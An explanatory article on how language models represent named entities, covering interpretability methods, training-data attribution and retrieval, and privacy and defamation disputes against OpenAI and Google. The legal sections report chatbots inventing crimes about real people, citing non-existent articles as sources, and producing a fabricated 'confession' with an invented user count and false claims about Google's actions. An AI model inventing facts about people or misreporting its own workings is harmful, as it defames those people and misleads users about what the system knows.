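# Explaining how language models represent named entities: training data, retrieval and the limits of self-report

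## What an entity representation is and what explaining one could mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. People often ask these models about named entities, which are particular people, places, organisations and works. The entity is the thing itself, such as the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A mention is text that refers to it, such as "Benoît Mandelbrot", "Mandelbrot" or "the mathematician". When a model processes a mention, it forms a pattern of internal activity called the entity representation, and later computation draws facts about the entity from that pattern.

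The pattern's training-data lineage is the set of documents that shaped what the model holds about the entity, along with their order and frequency. Many products also fetch text when a user asks a question, and the record of what they fetched is the retrieval history. The model usually contains neither record. This is a problem for a user who wants to check an answer, a person who demands the source of a false statement about themselves, and an auditor, meaning someone outside the development team who checks a model. Whether anyone can explain an entity representation to these people depends on what they want explained and what they can inspect.

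### From a name to an answer

Suppose a model receives the words "Mandelbrot's birthplace is the city of" and correctly outputs "Warsaw". Before the model processes the text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of entries. "France" has its own token, but *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) gives "Mand-el-bro-t" as an example of a name that takes four. Most names take more than one token, and in the paper's test set 87% of mentions did.

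Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a widely studied model). No layer replaces the vector; each computes an update and adds it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as the central pathway for information in the model. For the token at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as

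$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ is the output of the attention sublayer, which brings in information from other positions, and $m$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which works on one position at a time.

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The vector at "el" can take in information from "Mand" but not from "bro", so the final "t" is the first position where information from all four pieces can be combined. The word "birthplace" comes later in the sentence, so it can't affect the vector at "t". Anything that vector holds about Warsaw must therefore be part of the model's general information about Mandelbrot.

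Geva and colleagues found such a stock in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They converted the vector at a name's last token into a ranking of vocabulary entries. For "Iron Man" the top entries included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. Across many subjects, close to half of the top 50 entries in the higher layers also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. They then blocked attention from the end of the prompt to earlier positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words that state the relation ("birthplace", in the Mandelbrot sentence) cut the probability of the model's answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the name cut it by up to 60%, with the effect coming in later layers.

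In their account, early layers add facts about the entity to the last token of its name, information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt, and attention in the upper layers then copies the matching attribute there. They saw this last step in about 70% of predictions, so it was the usual route but not the only one.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) is consistent with the outline but complicates the details. It used activation patching, which means running the model on a donor prompt, saving an internal vector, substituting it for the corresponding vector during a run on another prompt, and checking whether the answer changes. If the donor prompt asks for the capital of Japan and the receiving prompt for the capital of France, the patch succeeds if the answer changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo". In early layers, swapping the vector at the input word succeeded 90–100% of the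 time, while swapping the vector at the end of the prompt succeeded about 2% of the time. In late layers the pattern reversed. The entity's identity is therefore present almost from the start, but it controls the answer only once it has moved to the end of the prompt. Agarwal's prompts were short fill-in-the-blank items, several about plurals and past tenses and none about people, so the exact layers probably do not carry over to Mandelbrot.

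The loading step is also usually spread across several layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for minimal sets of layers that a name has to pass through before the model can complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". These sets averaged about six layers in one model and eight in another, and the layers were often not consecutive. Roughly 80% of facts had at least one alternative set, usually deeper in the network.

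Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report an apparently almost opposite result in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. In Qwen2.5-7B, activating a single neuron was often enough to restore facts about one entity, though the evidence was weaker in six other models. The neuron may mark which entity the text means, with several layers then supplying the facts, but that is a guess. How models recall facts also differs between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that in Qwen-based models the earliest attention sublayers contribute more to recall than the MLPs that Geva and colleagues had singled out.

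### Two routes, and no record of the first

Everything so far concerns parametric memory, which is what a model can recall from its weights without any supplied text. A model can also answer using retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search step finds passages, such as a biography of Mandelbrot, and places them in the model's input before the question. Attention can then copy "Warsaw" from the passage. The user sees the same word either way, and both the weights and the passage can contribute to it at once.

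Parametric memory keeps no list of sources because of how training works. During training, the model processes a passage, assigns a probability to each next token, and receives an error score. An algorithm works out how each weight would have to change to lower the error and shifts all the weights slightly that way. The next batch of text shifts the same weights again. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes this process in plain language and adds that the models do not keep copies of the training text. Models can still reproduce some passages word for word, but those passages are not stored as files. The finished weights are the starting values plus the sum of all these shifts, and the individual shifts can't be recovered from the sum. The developer may well have kept the corpus, but there is no record of which document taught the model which thing.

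Developers could create such a link, at least in part. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, note that standard pretraining neglects attribution. They inserted an identifier into each training document so that the model could learn to output it. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, trained models to output a tag for the dataset behind a response, which is less specific than identifying a document. Developers have to choose either method before or during training, so neither helps with an existing model that was trained without the labels.

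### Four requests

"Explain why the model says Warsaw" can be a request for any of these:

- What does the internal state at "Mandelbrot" encode?
- How does that state produce the answer?
- Which training documents shaped it?
- Did this particular answer use retrieved text?

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Suppose an engineer shows that the vector at "t" encodes "Warsaw". The model might still have taken its answer from a passage in the input, without using the encoded fact. Even if the engineer traces the whole computation from "t", through particular attention heads, to the output, the trace would not show whether the fact came from an encyclopedia entry, an obituary or ten thousand forum posts, because any of these could have left the weights in much the same condition. A complete list of the training documents about Mandelbrot would not show whether the model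 drew on its weights at all for this answer.

A retrieval log proves that a biography was in the input, but if the model also outputs "Warsaw" with the search switched off, the biography may have made no difference. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance in language models, classes RAG as attribution that preserves provenance, as opposed to attribution inferred afterwards by looking for a matching source. That classification is fair to the record but too generous as a description of what the model did, since Khalifa and colleagues list the lack of any guarantee that the model relies on the retrieved text among RAG's major limitations.

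### Support and influence

The word "source" is ambiguous, which matters for every later attempt at tracing. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with eight billion parameters on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages. Given the prompt "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of", the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa". Two documents illustrate the ambiguity. One is a biographical note stating that Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The other is a profile of a different man, Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor of political science in California.

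The biographical note supports the answer because it contains the same claim, whether or not the model ever drew on it. A document influences a statement if the model would have been less likely to produce the statement without that document. TrackStar, the tracing method of Chang and colleagues, ranked the professor's profile as the most influential passage in the whole corpus, even though the profile does not support the answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that for rare names a model may fall back on statistical associations, such as those between names and nationalities. Here, the model presumably associated the first name with Ethiopia, and Ethiopia with its capital.

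*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the distinction between support and influence, calling them "corroborative" and "contributive" attribution. Support is a relation between two texts, so if another system outputs the same sentence, the same documents support it. Influence is specific to one model $M$ and its training set $D$. To measure the influence of a document $s$, one compares $M$ with a counterfactual model trained on $D$ without $s$.

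Whether a document contributed also depends on what counts as a change in the model's answer. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a document makes the model answer "3,475,000 meters", the claim is the same, so the document did not contribute in their sense. If the model instead answers "at least 3,000 kilometers", it no longer makes the precise claim, so the document did contribute.

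Retraining a large model once per document would take too much computation, so TrackStar estimates influence from the weight changes that each passage would cause. To test these estimates, Chang and colleagues gave the finished model one extra training step on a single passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In a test on Wikipedia sentences, those TrackStar ranked highest raised this probability by 0.90% on average, while sentences that state the fact outright raised it by 0.52%. This tests the effect of adding a document at the end of training, which is related to, but different from, the effect of removing it from the start. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still describe finding the most influential training data as a fundamental open problem.

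For well-known people, there may also be no good way, even in principle, to identify which document a model learned a fact from. If thousands of pages give Mandelbrot's birthplace, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has close to zero influence by the counterfactual test, although together they are the reason the model outputs "Warsaw".

### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's internal activity. It is usually a logistic regression, as described in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), which multiplies a vector of that activity by learned weights and converts the result into a probability that the property is present. For example, one could collect vectors for many names, label each person as born in Poland or not, train the probe on some names and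 test it on the rest. Probes can also separate entities that share a name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of around 0.9 out of 1 for identifying entities this way.

A probe can find only the properties its builder chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features without labels, using a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many thousands. People then have to interpret each feature, usually from the texts that activate it, and they can get this wrong. Morand and colleagues mention that Javier Ferrando and colleagues found an SAE feature that tracks how much information a model holds about an entity.

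Steering changes the activity instead of reading it. Researchers add a chosen direction to the vector and watch the output. To build a direction, they can average the vectors from prompts with some property and subtract the average vector for prompts with a different property. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) scaled their directions down to a tenth because stronger steering garbled the model's output.

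A probe can show that a model's activity correlates with a property, but not that a given answer depends on that activity. Bogdan and Lindsey also tested this dependence. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of characters and found that a probe could recover one character's trait from the tokens that describe the next character. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the information that Alice is tall should be available at Bob's tokens. But when they patched the activity there, the model's answer to whether the list contained anyone tall barely changed, whereas patching Alice's tokens did change it. The information at Bob's tokens did matter when the question was who came after Alice.

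A probe describes an ordinary run of the model, whereas patching and steering put the model into an artificial state and show what the activity can do in that state. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the model uses the alternative routes they report without intervention, or whether those routes are leftovers of training. For Mandelbrot, a probe could establish that "Warsaw" is readable at "t" in a normal run, and patching could establish that changing the vector at "t" changes the city. Together, these results would make a decent case that the model normally gets the answer from there, but they would not prove it, because the model could be using a backup route.

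### What an auditor can get at

Bogdan and Lindsey tested language models on sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which tie two people to one word. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did poorly, while the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. Bogdan and Lindsey could look inside the open models for a mechanism, but like many auditors, they could see only the closed models' outputs. They could therefore say only that the closed models may have developed a better strategy.

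Access to a model's weights makes probes, SAEs, patching and steering possible, but it does not include access to the training corpus. Influence estimates like those of Chang and colleagues need both. The index for those estimates alone took 87 terabytes, for one model and a corpus far smaller than those used to train commercial systems. The table treats the levels of access as cumulative and lists what each allows in principle.

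| Access | What the state encodes | How it produces the answer | Which training documents shaped it | Whether the answer used retrieved text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | Only what answers reveal | Hints from behaviour | Support from public documents; no influence | Compare answers with search on and off, if the product allows it |
| Weights | Probes and SAEs | Patching and steering | Little, without the corpus | Rerun a saved input without the passage |
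| Training data | Same as weights | Same as weights | Search for support; estimates of influence | Same as weights |

Access to the training data adds nothing in the last column because retrieval history is a separate record held by the product's operator. An auditor with the weights and the full corpus cannot reconstruct what a past search returned. A user whose chatbot displays the passages it fetched can see at least part of that record.

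## Two disputes over false statements about named people

People who have been falsely described by a chatbot usually want to know where the falsehood came from and to make it stop. Two disputes test how far they can achieve this. In Europe, the privacy group noyb has filed two complaints under data protection law against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In the United States, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for defamation, and his evidence includes output from Google's chatbots that reads like a confession. Neither dispute has yet produced a finding on why a model generated a particular false statement.

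### A wrong birth date

ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong birthday for a public figure, and in April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority. noyb did not name the man, but its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed that he was the complainant, as Fortune reported in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024).

The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. noyb set out its reading of that law in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024):

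- Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate.
- Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, and they can also ask for false information to be deleted.
- Article 15 lets people ask which data a company holds on them and what the sources are.

The regulation's wording on sources is a little weaker than noyb's. A company that did not collect the data from the person must give that person "any available information as to their source". The word "available" matters a lot for a language model, because the developer could identify sources only from the training documents it has kept.

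According to noyb, OpenAI refused Schrems's request to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so. It could filter or block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. It disclosed nothing about what data it had processed or where the data came from. In its case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb notes that OpenAI replied to the access request in June 2024, after the complaint, but that the reply still seemed incomplete.

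noyb has a good argument on sources. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf pointed out that a company can keep records of its training data, and so have at least some idea where its information comes from. OpenAI could presumably search whatever it kept for pages that mention Schrems and a birth date. That would find support for one date or another, though not influence, and it would still be far more than nothing. De Graaf also argued that technology has to follow the law and not the other way round. A company that chose to build a system it can't inspect is in a weak position to plead that it can't inspect it.

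OpenAI's position also has some merit. If no training document contains the wrong date, and the model only weakly associates Schrems with any particular day and outputs a plausible one, then there is no false record to correct and no source to disclose. Different wrong dates across answers would suggest that ChatGPT was guessing, while the same date each time would suggest that the weights favour it, though a model can also repeat its most likely guess. noyb reports only that the answers were repeatedly incorrect. Blocking a public figure's name would also remove correct information that other people have a legitimate interest in.

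### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

The error in noyb's next case was much worse. Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian who has never held public office or a prominent job. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), he asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described a man convicted of murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also said that he had tried to murder a third son and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody has accused Holmen of a crime, but Trondheim is his home town and he has three sons. noyb also calls the age gap in the story "eerily similar" to the real one. The public version of the complaint blacks out the real age gap.

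In noyb's view, the true details make the violation worse because they tie the story to an identifiable man. They may also be evidence that the model had learned something about Holmen. Some training documents may have mentioned him and his family, and the model may have combined what it learned with an invented crime. It is also possible that the model had learned nothing about him and guessed. His name is recognisably Norwegian and Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so the model could have reached the right town through the same sort of association that led the model studied by Chang and colleagues from an Ethiopian first name to Addis Ababa.

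Three sons are less likely to be a coincidence. Together, the town and the number and sex of the children make it more likely that the model had information about Holmen, but how much more likely depends on how often it would produce a similar story about anyone with a Norwegian name. One could test this by giving the same model a thousand invented Norwegian names and counting the answers that include Trondheim and three sons, but noyb reports no such test. There is also a selection effect, because people are more likely to complain about an answer with uncannily accurate details than about one that is wrong in every detail.

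heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* compares the case with that of a long-serving court reporter whom ChatGPT also turned into a criminal. There the cause seems fairly clear: ChatGPT had mixed the man up with the cases he wrote about. His articles would then be an example of influence without support, because they put his name near descriptions of crimes but contain no claim that he committed them. Nobody has pointed to comparable documents for Holmen, and heise online describes the reason for the murder story as completely unclear.

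### What changed when ChatGPT searched the web

ChatGPT had stopped giving the false answer by the time noyb filed the Holmen complaint in March 2025. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb attributes this to ChatGPT now searching the web when a user asks who someone is. It adds that the incorrect data may remain inside the model.

noyb may be right, but the before-and-after comparison can't show it, because two things changed at once. In the complaint itself, noyb describes the update as a new model that incorporates web searches. If search made the difference, ChatGPT's answers changed because they now drew on retrieved pages, and the model might still produce the murder story with search switched off. If the new model made the difference, the change was in parametric memory. Running both models with search off would separate these explanations, although outsiders may no longer have access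 to the old one.

noyb also notes that ChatGPT by default feeds users' conversations back into training, so the false story could itself become training text. It concludes that Holmen can't be sure the output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. But even retraining would not guarantee this. If a document in the corpus caused the story, retraining on the same corpus could bring it back, and if the model was guessing, a new model might guess something equally bad.

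Noyb requests an order to delete the output and to "fine-tune" the model, i.e. train it further on a smaller set of examples, until its results about Holmen are accurate. A regulator that sees only outputs would find compliance hard to check, since correct answers to ten phrasings of a question don't rule out a false answer to an eleventh. Teaching a model accurate facts about a private person also puts more of that person's data into it, so training it to decline the question might suit Holmen better.

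### Where the complaints stand

European regulators have not decided either case. noyb's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, listed the birth-date complaint as pending in about October 2026, two years and five months after filing. Its log for the Holmen case also showed that complaint as pending in late November, with no new entry since June 2025.

Both complaints have ended up with the Irish Data Protection Commission. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The Cross-Border Data Forum writes that OpenAI triggered this rule in February 2024 by establishing an Irish company. noyb tried to keep the Holmen case in Norway by complaining only about OpenAI's American company. It argued that the Dublin office was mostly a sales operation, but the Irish authority still took the lead.

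Canadian regulators have progressed further. PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026) reports that a joint investigation by four of them concluded in May 2026 that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy laws in developing and deploying ChatGPT. Accuracy was one of the seven issues they examined. But they investigated the service as a whole, while a person in Holmen's position wants an explanation of one answer.

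### Why a public list of training data would not help much

Article 53 of a separate EU law, the AI Act, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers name the large public datasets they used and describe other data, such as licensed material, user data and synthetic text, in more general terms. For text scraped from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by volume, though smaller companies can list fewer.

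If such a summary named a Norwegian newspaper's website, Holmen would learn that the developer took a lot of text from that site, but not whether any of the pages mentioned him, whether the developer filtered those pages out before training, or how many copies remained. If the only page about him were on a small local site, the domain might fall outside the listed tenth, so he would learn even less from its absence from the list than from its presence.

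More detail about the training data would solve only part of this problem. With a searchable index of every training document, Holmen could look for documents that support the claim, but he couldn't tell which ones influenced the model's output. If the model made up the murders without any document about them, even a complete list of sources would not contain the source of that claim.

### Starbuck v. Google

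Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in the Delaware Superior Court in October 2025. He is seeking $15 million, according to Dataconomy's *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case* (2025). His *Complaint* (2025) lists 22 false statements that he attributes to Google's AI tools, mainly Gemma and Gemini, between August and October 2025. They include claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Google does not contend that any of these claims are true.

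The chatbots also made claims about where their answers came from. In 2023, Starbuck asked Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, for its sources, and it listed links to articles, videos, social media posts and books. Starbuck alleges that none of these items existed. Some links were dead, and others led to real websites without the claimed content. In 2025, Gemma cited the congressional committee's report on January 6, which is real but does not mention Starbuck. Another output attributed an article, with a headline and date, to a named *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had never written it.

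If this account is accurate, the source reports failed even the easier test of support and gave no information about influence. They still looked convincing, because readers who see a newspaper's name beside a reporter's name tend to assume the article can be looked up.

A similar problem can arise when a product does search for text. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear with search results. James Keene, whose time as a prison informant is the subject of the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over summaries about him. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that one of them described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not contain that claim. One guess is that the system confused him with the convict he informed on, much as ChatGPT confused the court reporter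 with the people in his stories. Anyone can check old versions of the Wikipedia article for the claim, but only Google's retrieval history could show whether the system had fetched the article.

### The chatbot's "admissions"

Starbuck's most unusual evidence is Gemini output from September 2025. In reply to a prompt that he does not quote, Gemini generated text describing its "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him. Further output attributed this to "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google executives disagree with politically. It also put the number of users who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917, and included a claim that Gemini had tried and failed to flag the problem to Google. Starbuck treats all of this as admissions by Google's own product.

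Google objects that most of his complaint is about a system that routinely produces falsehoods about him, yet he asks the court to believe its output when it helps his case. Google also blames his "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations", as Dataconomy reports, and complains that he has not supplied the exact prompts. The prompts matter because a leading question can largely determine the answer. If a user tells a chatbot that its maker is deliberately smearing someone and asks it to admit this, it is fairly likely to produce a confession whether or not the accusation is true.

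Starbuck's own complaint contains good support for Google's objection, because it describes at least two earlier confessions that mixed truth with new fabrications. When he asked Bard in 2023 whether it had lied about him, the answer included a statement that Google had acknowledged the error and apologized to him. Starbuck says Google did neither. In August 2025, Gemma retracted a claim of sexual abuse as fabricated, but the same reply described other accusations by the same invented women.

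Starbuck can reasonably reply that an unreliable model's output can still be accurate, and no one disputes the part of Gemini's confession that says it fabricated claims about him. His case also rests on other evidence. His lawyers sent Google written notices on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. He says other companies' chatbots did not produce these claims when he checked. He also reports that Bard generated arguments for executing him but refused a similar request about the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. That comparison is suggestive at best, because it is a single pair of prompts and Bard's arguments built on the false extremist profile it had already generated for him.

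The confession has several parts, and they are not equally credible. The admission of fabrication is true but shows little about self-knowledge, because a user who has just pointed out the falsehoods has handed the model everything it needs to agree. The count of users is the least believable part. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so they can't contain a running total of what it has told them. Gemini would have needed access to Google's usage logs, and nothing in the complaint suggests it had any. Starbuck gives the figure in his account of September 9 and again as the total on the day he filed, six weeks later, although he alleges more false statements in between. (This could just be loose drafting, but a real counter should have gone up.)

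The claim of an engineered bias is harder to dismiss on principle, because developers do shape models' behaviour through further training and hidden instructions, and researchers can test whether a model can describe traits it acquired this way. But Gemini's output also described the motives of Google's executives, who had supposedly set out to silence a critic. The model could have had information about those motives only if somebody had included it in the training data or the input.

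### What the judge decided

On July 24, Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The opinion contains no findings of fact. At this stage, a Delaware court accepts a plaintiff's specific allegations as true and asks only whether he could conceivably win. Adams writes that the court "intends to convey no agreement with the truth" of what Starbuck alleges.

The claim about the user count survived under that standard. Adams held it at least possible that Google's AI tracks the users it gives information to, that it had counted correctly, and that Starbuck had not improperly manipulated it into producing the number. The claim of engineered bias survived too. Adams declined to rule out that the tool "can review and understand its own programming and design", that it therefore knows of a deliberate bias, and that it reported this accurately. The judge called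 the theory "sensational" and left it open to re-examination once there is evidence.

The ruling would probably have been much the same without the confession. Starbuck had to allege that false statements reached other people, and he describes two strangers who approached him about them. Because he is a public figure, he also had to allege "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. On actual malice, the judge also relied on the legal notices, Starbuck's earlier public posts to Google staff and the invented sources.

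Google had pointed to *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case that OpenAI won in May 2025. Adams found it a poor guide because the Georgia court ruled after discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over evidence. That court had proof of the warnings users saw and unrebutted testimony from OpenAI's expert. In Delaware, the judge did not even have the text of Google's warnings in evidence.

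The cases also differ in what the company allegedly knew. Walters argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up, but he had no evidence that anyone there could have known that the particular output would probably be false. Starbuck alleges that he told Google its tools were generating falsehoods about him, and that they continued to do so after he told it. This seems a much better argument than the confession, but it depends on what his notices said, and the court has not seen them. If they identified the same false claims, he has the evidence of the company's knowledge that Walters lacked.

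There seems to have been no later ruling in Starbuck's case as of early December 2026. If he reaches trial, he will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and the mere possibility that a chatbot understands its own design won't be enough.

### What technical evidence would have to settle

For Schrems and Holmen, the main question is whether the model held any information about them or was guessing. Repeating the same prompts and trying them with invented names would give some indication from outputs alone. Examining the model's internal state could add to this. Only OpenAI can search the training corpus, a search that could show whether any document supports the wrong birthday or mentions Holmen's family.

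For Keene, and for Holmen after the update, the operators could rerun the logged inputs without the fetched pages to find out what the retrieved text contributed.

The main question in Starbuck's case is whether the falsehoods were specific to him. In a November 2025 letter to Google's chief executive, Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) reports the company's explanation that Gemma's defamatory outputs are "hallucinations" inherent to all large language models, but she sees them as part of a pattern of political bias. If Google is right, Gemma should produce similar falsehoods about people who are about as well known as Starbuck, whatever their politics, whereas political bias would lead it to produce more of them, or worse ones, about conservatives.

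Outsiders can run this test on Gemma without waiting for discovery because it is an open-weight model, though they would need to know which version and settings Starbuck used. Blackburn says more than 200 million people have downloaded Gemma, and Google's decision to remove it from its AI Studio website did not affect their copies. A political skew in the results would not prove that Google intended it, since skewed training text could cause one by accident. Evidence of intent would have to come from Google's records of how it chose training data, what instructions it gave the models and what its staff wrote to each other.

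Google's records should settle most of the narrower questions the confession raises. The complete conversation would show whether Starbuck's prompts suggested the answer. The product's configuration would show whether Gemini could read usage logs or send reports to Google's staff, and the logs would show how many people had received false statements about him. If Gemini could not read the logs, it made up the figure of 2,843,917, even if the real number was close.

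## What can be read from a model's internal state about a name

OpenAI could most directly check whether its model was guessing about Holmen by examining the model's internal state as it processed his name. Researchers can detect fairly well from this state which entity a name refers to and whether the model can recall facts about it, at least in the small models used in most of the experiments. It is much less clear whether the models use the signals that researchers detect.

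### Which entity, and which name

An entity representation can't explain much if it is the same for every entity with the same name. Sakata and colleagues tested five models for this problem, the newest of them Llama 3 8B. Some of the mentions they used were ambiguous, such as "Georgia", which can be a country or a US state. Others referred to one entity by several very different names. They fed each sentence to the model twice and took the vector at the mention's last token in the second copy, so that it could draw on the whole sentence.

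They then measured how well each entity's vectors formed their own cluster. Purity is the share of vectors in the cluster that belong to the entity, and inverse purity is the share of the entity's vectors that fall inside the cluster. On a score combining both measures, where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 for entities with several names. In Llama 2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8, by which point the two Georgias had separated. The hardest cases were entities whose names have almost no letters in common, such as the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which also appears in text as "Taugrés". Llama 2 7B scored only about 0.5 on these.

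The scores depend partly on the entity labels. Before clustering, the researchers compressed each vector to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis, which uses those labels to choose directions that separate the entities. Older word vectors that ignore context did much worse after the same compression, so the models contain information that distinguishes the entities. But an auditor can't assume that a model treats two spellings of a person's name as one person, and should test each spelling separately.

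Morand and colleagues tested whether a model can reproduce a name from its internal state. They took the vector at the last token of a name and gave it to the model without the rest of the text. For each layer, they trained one extra input vector that prompts the model to write the name out. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. This figure is slightly low because "New York City" counts as a failure if the original text had "NYC". When they trained the same method on random three-token stretches of text, it recovered only 9% of them, so the models seem to process names differently from arbitrary strings.

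How often a name appears in the Pile, a large public training corpus, mattered more for reconstructing it than how many tokens it takes. This suggests that the vector holds enough information to identify a common name, and that the model's weights supply the spelling. Holmen's name would probably be hard to reconstruct even if the model had seen it a few times.

A failed reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the information is missing, especially since different read-out methods can give different results for the same state. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions of everyday objects and looked for the objects' names in the resulting states. A similarity measure and activation patching both found name information, while a method that has the model put its own state into words performed near chance.

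### Sorting known names from unknown ones

A model can represent a name well without being able to recall anything about the entity it refers to. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. They worked mainly with small models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

"Do I Know This Entity?" takes about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and has the model complete statements about each one, such as who directed a film. It counts an entity as known if the model gets at least two attributes right and as unknown if the model gets all of them wrong, and it discards the rest. The paper acknowledges that lucky guesses can put an entity in the wrong group. The sorting uses only the model's answers, so "known" means that the model can recall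 facts about the entity, not that anyone found it in the training data.

Next, they passed the vector at the last token of each name through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates a vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

where $d_j$ is a fixed direction for feature $j$, $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is active on this input, and $b$ is a constant. For each feature, layer $\ell$ and entity type $t$, they computed the fraction $f$ of names on which the feature was active, and took the difference between unknown and known names:

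$$s_{\ell,j}^{t} = f_{\ell,j}^{\text{unknown},t} - f_{\ell,j}^{\text{known},t}$$

A feature that is active on every unknown film and no known film scores 1 for films. To find a feature that works for all four types, they selected

$$\arg\max_{\ell,j}\ \min_{t}\ s_{\ell,j}^{t}$$

They scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that separated films perfectly but did nothing for cities would score 0 overall. They chose the known-entity feature the same way, with the difference reversed, after excluding any feature that was active on more than 2% of random text.

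The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In the smallest Gemma model, which has two billion parameters and 26 layers, the separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-entity feature was active on the real versions.

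An obvious worry is that the features merely track how predictable a name's tokens are. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on web text and found almost no correlation (0.067 at most). They also tried 283 titles of songs that came out after the models' training data ended:

| Model | Unknown-entity feature active | Known-entity feature active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
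| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The pattern is in the expected direction, but there are many exceptions. In Gemma 2 9B, the known-entity feature was active on more than a fifth of the songs that the model should have had no text about. Some new songs reuse old titles, which may account for part of this. The unknown-entity feature also missed nearly half of the titles in both Gemma models. These features separate groups of names well, but a reading for one name is much weaker evidence.

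### What steering the features does

Ferrando and colleagues then tested how the features affect the model's answers. They steered the model by replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha d_j$ at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. They used the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained to decline some questions it couldn't answer.

On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for every entity type in the 2B model. It also made the model refuse to answer when asked about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity feature lowered refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a made-up player it had declined to discuss without steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals. Steering therefore seems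 to produce refusals more easily than invented answers.

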